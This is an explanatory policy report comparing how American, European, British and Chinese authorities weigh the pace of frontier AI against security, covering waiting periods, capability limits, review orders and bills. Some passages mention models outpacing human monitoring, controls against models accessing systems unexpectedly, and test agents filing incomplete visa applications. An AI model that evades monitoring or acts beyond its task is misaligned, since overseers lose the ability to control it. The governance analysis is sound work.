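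Tech Trenches' critical newsletter *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that no outsider saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. It infers that Anthropic did move something, because the company had already told investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. It also points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so the products that currently bring in money arrived as usual. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. A purchase by index funds may explain part of the rise, but investors clearly didn't regard the delay as a disaster.

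Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, who could in principle check the dates of a delay and the work done during it. They can count the staff who changed jobs and test whether a thief could copy the model's parameters, but they have no accepted way to estimate from those findings how much the delay lowered the chance of catastrophe.

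### Waiting periods and capability limits

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay. Companies should admit embedded evaluators, democratic governments and industry should govern the pace of AI together, and the United States should coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In his November essay, he turned the second step into five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using a new model to build a better one, and meet safety standards that rise with a model's capability. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that fell short.

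The waiting period is the newest idea. Amodei proposes a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model before using it to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which it may use the new model for security and safety research but not for research that makes future models more capable. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement by giving human researchers time to study each model before it influences its successor.

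How much this slows progress depends on how much better the new model is at research. While a company waits, it can keep using the old model. If research goes k times as fast with the new one, then a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − 1/k) days

for each generation of models:

| Speed with the new model (k) | Lost in a 14-day wait | Lost in a 60-day wait | Lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
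| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

A waiting period thus slows development only slightly while AI contributes little to AI research, and slows it more as recursive self-improvement gets stronger. This is attractive because the rule has the most effect when people have the most reason to fear losing control. But a company could reduce the slowdown by building fewer models with larger jumps between them, which would make each step more dangerous. It could also describe capability research as safety research, and under Anthropic's trial the company itself decides which research counts as safety research.

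People disagree about how large k is today. Amodei thinks AI's contribution has been the main cause of the recent acceleration, and METR's researchers also attribute much of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributes his company's faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation. If he is right, waiting periods would slow OpenAI only slightly for now. But he expects AI to help find better training methods as soon as 2027, and warns in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) that models could then advance faster than people's ability to monitor them.

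Pachocki's answer, published on 22 November, is a common limit on capability. Developers would agree not to go beyond it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the present practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The limit would rest partly on perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's own measurements, as the logarithm of perplexity:

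| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| The model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

The differences look tiny, but the gain from GPT-4 to the third model accompanied a change from an unreliable assistant to a system that can do original mathematics. A small error in setting the limit could therefore allow much more capable systems than intended. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so another company can't compare them with results on its own data. Pachocki also acknowledges that letting a model reason for longer makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could stay within the limit and still build a much more dangerous system, so he wants other measurements as well. He doesn't propose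 a first limit or a starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for the whole industry. Developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold. There should also be a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, and this limit can rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They justify the limit by arguing, in the post quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". Amodei's waiting periods don't address this risk. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend mainly on whether people can monitor the models, which has become harder as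 the models have improved.

A waiting period fixes the length of the delay in advance, but not how much safety it adds. Under OpenAI's limits, developers instead have to wait until the safeguards are good enough, which could take a very long time. Gan's risk ceiling is similar. In his scenario, it delays development by 12 months if safety research works as well as he assumes, 25 months if it works half as well, and 52 months if it works a quarter as well. Few companies would keep to a voluntary limit for four years, especially if they suspected a rival of exceeding it. OpenAI already complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

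## How governments weigh speed against security

A government can set one safety standard for every laboratory under its authority, while OpenAI can't make its rivals adopt standards comparable to its own. Four choices show how a government weighs speed against security: which benefits it cites, who has to prove that a model is safe or dangerous, when someone checks the model, and whether anyone can stop it.

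The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive. Suppose developers finish 20 models, and tests show that 14 are harmless and one is dangerous but leave doubts about the other five. The government can stop only one model if it has to prove danger, but six must wait if developers have to prove safety. Such doubts are common with frontier models. For example, AISI and OpenAI got conflicting results when they tested GPT-6 Astra.

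### The American case for speed

The Trump administration made its fullest argument for speed in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan predicts that AI will bring an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once, with new materials, medicines and ways to harness energy. It also presents AI as a race whose winner will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. It therefore calls for agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding AI-related funding. It also calls for government experts to test frontier models for national security risks in partnership with developers, but developers don't have to take part.

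In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Payne (2025), in *White House Executive Order*, explains that the order seeks a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directs the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify laws that conflict with the policy. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so these laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them.

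Trump kept to this position when company leaders asked for a slower pace in September 2026. According to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026), he replied, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

### How the June 2026 order works

By then the administration had already made one concession to security. Claude Mythos Preview had shown in April how well a model could find and exploit flaws in software, and officials spent weeks drafting an order on testing such models. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but put it off that day, saying he didn't want to undermine the American position against China, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text, which sets up this process:

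1. Government agencies develop classified tests of cyber capability and a threshold for dangerous models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
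4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The Treasury sets up a separate clearinghouse with the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. No official approves or refuses a release, and the order says the process does not authorise mandatory licensing.

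An earlier draft gave the government 90 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 a "game changer", because companies can run the review alongside their other preparations for release, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). His argument amounts to

added delay = length of the review − time for other preparations, or zero if the preparations take longer

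If a company needs 45 days for its own final tests, a 30-day review adds no delay and a 90-day review adds 45 days. Sacks also expects the process to cover only models with a large jump in cyber capability, so most new versions would not need review. Altman said the order "gets the balance right", which is understandable if the review delays his company only a little.

Thirty days is also of limited use to defenders because, as the earlier example of repair times showed, an organisation may need months to install a patch. How long partners have the model before its public release therefore matters more than the government's own month, but the order sets no minimum for it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) adds that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. The tests also cover only cyber capability, so a model that was unremarkable at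 hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not qualify for review.

### Voluntary in law, less so in practice

The administration completed the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but kept it secret. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

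The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) relays an Axios report, based on three sources, that the framework exempts open-source models and limits employees' use of a new model during the 30-day review. If that is right, the review may slow development as well as release. By the previous section's formula for waiting periods, a company whose research goes twice as fast with the new model would lose up to 15 days. The exemption is a serious gap because open-weight models soon match the cyber skills of closed ones, so a dangerous capability that the government reviewed when only a few companies had it could later be released for anyone to download without review.

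Officials have also influenced who gets new models. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the latest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a government can pressure a company without formally approving its releases.

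De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, gives two examples of such pressure from that summer. An export-control order took Anthropic's frontier models offline for 19 days, and OpenAI spent two weeks releasing GPT-5.6 only to selected users. De Mooy accepts that security reviews are reasonable but wants the government to publish its thresholds and time limits. Export rules have long done this for encryption. Companies could look up the key length that triggered a restriction, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

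The United States can therefore stop a model without a law written for that purpose. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the new federal task force, has said the administration would probably use export controls again if a company did not cooperate, according to the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* The institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that a future administration could use such powers against a company whose model it considers politically biased. That is a good reason to put written limits on the power, but a weaker reason to withhold it entirely, because a government that can't act lawfully in an emergency will probably improvise, as this one did.

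### The accord and the task force

On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House accord, which commits the companies to internal controls and outside auditing. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no limit on the pace of development, and it doesn't define what counts as a breach or name an agency to decide.

The companies filled in some details on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX and agreed on these dates:

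| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

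The auditors will start up to a month before the companies have to adopt the minimum standards, which gives the auditors a chance to comment on weak standards. But the companies write the standards themselves, and an auditor can check only whether a company meets the standards it wrote.

Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Its chairman, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a few days before his appointment, he rejected a pause, arguing that the United States shouldn't back away while other countries go ahead. He thinks existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI.

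Liability works best for harm that a company can afford to compensate. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the customer can sue, which gives the developer a reason to be careful. But a disaster that cost hundreds of billions of dollars could bankrupt the developer before it had compensated everyone, so liability would give it too little reason to prevent the disaster.

Clayton also compares AI with aviation, where the government promoted flying and safety together. But American regulators must certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and the manufacturer has to show that the design meets published standards. A close comparison with aviation would therefore support much stricter rules for frontier models.

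The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October. It adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for recommendations that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models. The task force discussed no new rules at the meeting.

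The task force's most concrete work so far is on reporting. Michael is building a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches and other incidents. Clayton wants developers to answer for what their agents do. As an example of why the task force is considering mandatory reporting, he cited Anthropic agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Mandatory reports would take developers little time. But a report only helps if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff failed to act on some of their own warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

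### Bills in Congress

The first serious attempt at a federal law was a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. They later split it into separate bills and put the rules for the most capable models in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Large developers would have had to publish their plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. Obernolte said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

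In return, the June draft would have freed companies for three years from state laws on how developers build models, though states could still have regulated how people use them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that this provision drew the most opposition. A single national rule saves a company from following several different ones, but if the national rule is weaker, people in the stricter states lose protection.

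By December the proposed trade-off had changed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What a developer must meet | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
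| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Disclosure and audits, but no binding federal safety standards | Trahan has revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced it |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards before internal or external use | A discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |

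The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses pace. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow, or how much compute and other resources go into frontier development. It could also require meaningful human oversight, and so could prohibit fully automated AI research. Checks before internal use would also close the gap that lets a company use an unreleased model to build the next one. The revised FRONTIER Act takes a milder approach to recursive self-improvement. It would require disclosure and audits, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

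Under the SAFE draft, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate continued, the length would grow about fourteenfold in 18 months. Regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards, and a bad standard could block useful models without making anyone safer. But if a regulator spends 18 months writing tests for today's models, those tests may no longer distinguish between the new ones, as happened with AISI's cyber tasks.

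The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from July, would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026). That ability is useful whoever has the authority to order a shutdown, but it doesn't extend to downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

None of these proposals was law in early December, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, they would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a presidential veto. A law on frontier models will therefore probably need either Trump's signature or broad Republican support. A new House caucus on AI safety and innovation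 has members from both parties, but they may not vote for limits on the pace of AI development.

### State laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might hold back innovation that serves the public.

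A year later he signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow what they have published. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation. The law gives the public and the state more information, but it doesn't let the state block a release.

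New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The June congressional draft would have replaced all three states' laws with federal rules, according to Trahan's office.

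The states' influence may grow. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Lau and colleagues think states could move faster than Congress. Lotz reports that Amodei wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. His competitors may prefer a single set of rules. But one good safety plan could satisfy several states if each only requires a company to publish its own plan. Compliance costs would rise much more if states set conflicting limits on the models themselves.

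### European Union: powers over models, more time for users

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to manage the risks of powerful models before and after releasing them on the European market. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, meaning that its failures could cause large-scale harm. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission accepts this argument, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

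These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce the risks. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines for model developers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, far more than a $1 million fine from California.

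The Act splits the burden of proof between developers and the Commission. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model but has to gather evidence that it meets the rules, while the Commission has to find a problem before it can order the model off the market. The Act also mostly exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so it may do little about a company that keeps its most dangerous model for internal research, where several of the 2026 incidents began.

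The EU has also given companies more time to comply with other parts of the Act. High-risk duties apply to AI that helps decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or public benefits, and to AI that helps keep critical infrastructure safe. A legislative package called the Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for most of these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

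The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. Without them, companies would have had to guess which documents and tests regulators would accept, and might have paid consultants for work they later had to repeat. Small companies would have suffered most, because they have fewer lawyers. The Commission also hoped simpler rules would help European companies compete. It estimated that its wider package of digital reforms could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

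More than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions opposed the package and called it a historic rollback of digital rights. They worry that the delay will leave people facing automated decisions without the promised safeguards for at least 16 more months. If software wrongly rejects a job applicant, for instance, the employer won't yet have to meet the Act's requirements on human oversight and record-keeping. People may lack these safeguards even after the delay ends, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market until their makers change the design significantly. Companies now have longer to sell systems that qualify for this exemption.

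The postponement doesn't affect the Commission's powers over frontier models, so it is weak evidence of how the EU weighs speed against the risk of cyberattack or loss of control. It matters more for infrastructure, because an operator could install an AI system in a water works before the specific duties apply, and the system might stay in service for decades. Other safety laws still cover the plant, but they may not address how the AI behaves in a rare emergency.

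### United Kingdom: expert tests without a law

The British government also emphasises growth. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could raise productivity growth by up to 1.5 percentage points a year. It puts the gains at an average of up to £47 billion a year over a decade. The plan proposes more compute, better access to public data and faster adoption of AI in public services.

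The British government's security policy depends largely on AISI, which it founded in 2023. The institute's tests have been among the most informative in the world, but it has no legal right to see a model before release and can't block the release if the results are bad. Developers cooperate because they value its expertise and its good opinion. This voluntary arrangement avoids delaying safe models and lets the institute's experts change their tests without waiting for Parliament. However, the government may lose access to models when it most needs to test them.

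In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. An American official said the United States wanted to secure its own systems first. Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had made available only to some American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said the institute still tests some of the most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.

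The American request has some logic, because a model that can find flaws in American systems is dangerous if it leaks. But AISI's tests of Astra found a problem that OpenAI's own tests had largely missed, so the United States may also lose a useful warning if AISI gets the next model later or not at all. The request also weakens British diplomacy. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico report, describes access to models as central to Britain's plan to lead work on a global AI agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

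In 2024 the British government said it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but Britain still has no such law. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator. The committee's main concern was human rights, so its bill would reach far beyond frontier models. A much shorter law that gave AISI a right to test models before their British release would fix part of the problem. But a developer could respond by releasing its models later in Britain, and the delay would hurt British customers.

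### China: promotion and control together

China's government pushes AI into the economy more directly than any of the others. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" policy, which set targets of more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer services, health care and government. Its targets measure how widely people use AI, which a country can increase without having the world's best model.

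The same government controls AI services closely. Its interim rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, commit the state to giving equal weight to development and security. If a service offered to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A later rule, in force since September 2025, requires labels on AI-generated content.

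A technical standard sets out the requirements for the assessment. The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of at least 500 questions that it should not answer. To prevent excessive caution, it may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it should answer. The provider therefore has to show that a service is acceptable before the public can use it, which is a heavier burden than under current American rules.

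But most of these tests examine what a model says, including whether it challenges the political system, rather than whether it can break into a network. A 95% refusal rate would also be far too low for requests for help with biological weapons, because an attacker can keep asking. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which officials updated in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it isn't binding.

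China's interim rules apply to services for the public on the mainland and exempt research that doesn't offer such a service. A company can therefore keep training a stronger model while it waits to launch its current one. Officials can order a provider to suspend a service that breaks the rules, and the Chinese state has many informal ways to make a company comply. China clearly has the power to stop a model, but its published rules give little indication of when it would do so because of a cyber or biological danger.

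China's domestic policy shows that the government will accept some delay before a public launch to keep control over information. It is weak evidence that China will race ahead regardless of risk, and equally weak evidence that it would accept a slowdown, because its willingness to delay frontier training depends more on its rivalry with the United States.

### No government has published the full calculation

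No government in this comparison appears to have published an estimate comparing the benefits of faster AI with its security risks. The British plan gives a figure for income, and British agencies publish detailed tests and threat assessments, but the government hasn't combined the two. The Commission estimated the savings from less paperwork, but not the harm that the postponed duties would have prevented. The American order describes both benefits and dangers without quantifying either. The study that Clayton's task force commissioned covers three areas of risk, so it may leave out the benefits.

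A rough calculation isn't difficult. Suppose a cyber disaster would cost $500 billion, in line with Amodei's warning of damage in the hundreds of billions. On Acemoglu's estimate of AI's benefits, a month of delay costs the United States about $17 billion, so it would be worth the cost if it lowered the chance of the disaster by at least 3.4 percentage points. On the middle estimate, a month costs $175 billion, and the delay would have to lower the chance by 35 points, which a month of safety work is unlikely to achieve. These calculations leave out lives and the lead over China, and nobody knows how much a month would lower the chance. But publishing them would let people see which assumption a policy depends on.

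Governments have understandable reasons not to publish such a figure. Some of the evidence about attacks is secret, and an official who wrote that a policy would cause a certain number of deaths would face furious criticism even if the alternative were worse. Yet governments routinely make such estimates for road safety and air pollution. Without an estimate for AI, they can justify whichever policy they want, citing China to support speed or a recent incident to support caution.

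### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up. Gallup asked a more balanced question in 2025, and 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. According to Hashim and colleagues, a late 2026 poll for the newsletter Transformer found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

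The November elections are less direct evidence. One exit poll found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many of these voters may have worried about electricity bills, water or noise. Someone who votes against a data centre near home doesn't necessarily want slower medical research, although fewer data centres would eventually slow frontier AI development.

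Answers might also change if the questions mentioned specific losses. Gallup told people that progress would be slower, but not that a cancer treatment might come later or that China might catch up. It also didn't tell them how likely a disaster was. The polls are good evidence that voters don't share Trump's priority on speed, but they show little about how many months of delay voters would accept.

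### The answers compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The row for Congress describes proposals, not law.

| Government | Benefits it cites | Who must prove what | When someone checks | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Growth, science, cyber defence, lead over China | Developers don't have to prove safety, though officials can press them to cooperate | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, voluntarily and for cyber capability only | No dedicated licensing power, but the government has used export controls |
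| United States, bills in Congress | Innovation and American leadership | Varies, with developers needing approval under MONITOR and having to meet federal standards under SAFE | Before release, and under SAFE also before internal use | The federal government, under all three bills |
| California | Innovation that serves the public | Developers publish their own safety plans and must follow them | At release and after incidents | No power to block a release under SB 53 |
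| European Union | Competitiveness and wider use of trustworthy AI | Developers document safety, and the Commission must find a problem before it restricts a model | Before and after a model enters the market, without prior approval | The Commission, within the EU market |
| United Kingdom | Productivity and better public services | Developers have no general duty to prove a frontier model safe | Often before release, if the developer agrees | AISI has no power to stop one |
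| China | Productivity and use of AI throughout the economy | Providers of certain public services must show that they meet official standards | Before public launch, with most tests on content | The authorities can suspend a service |
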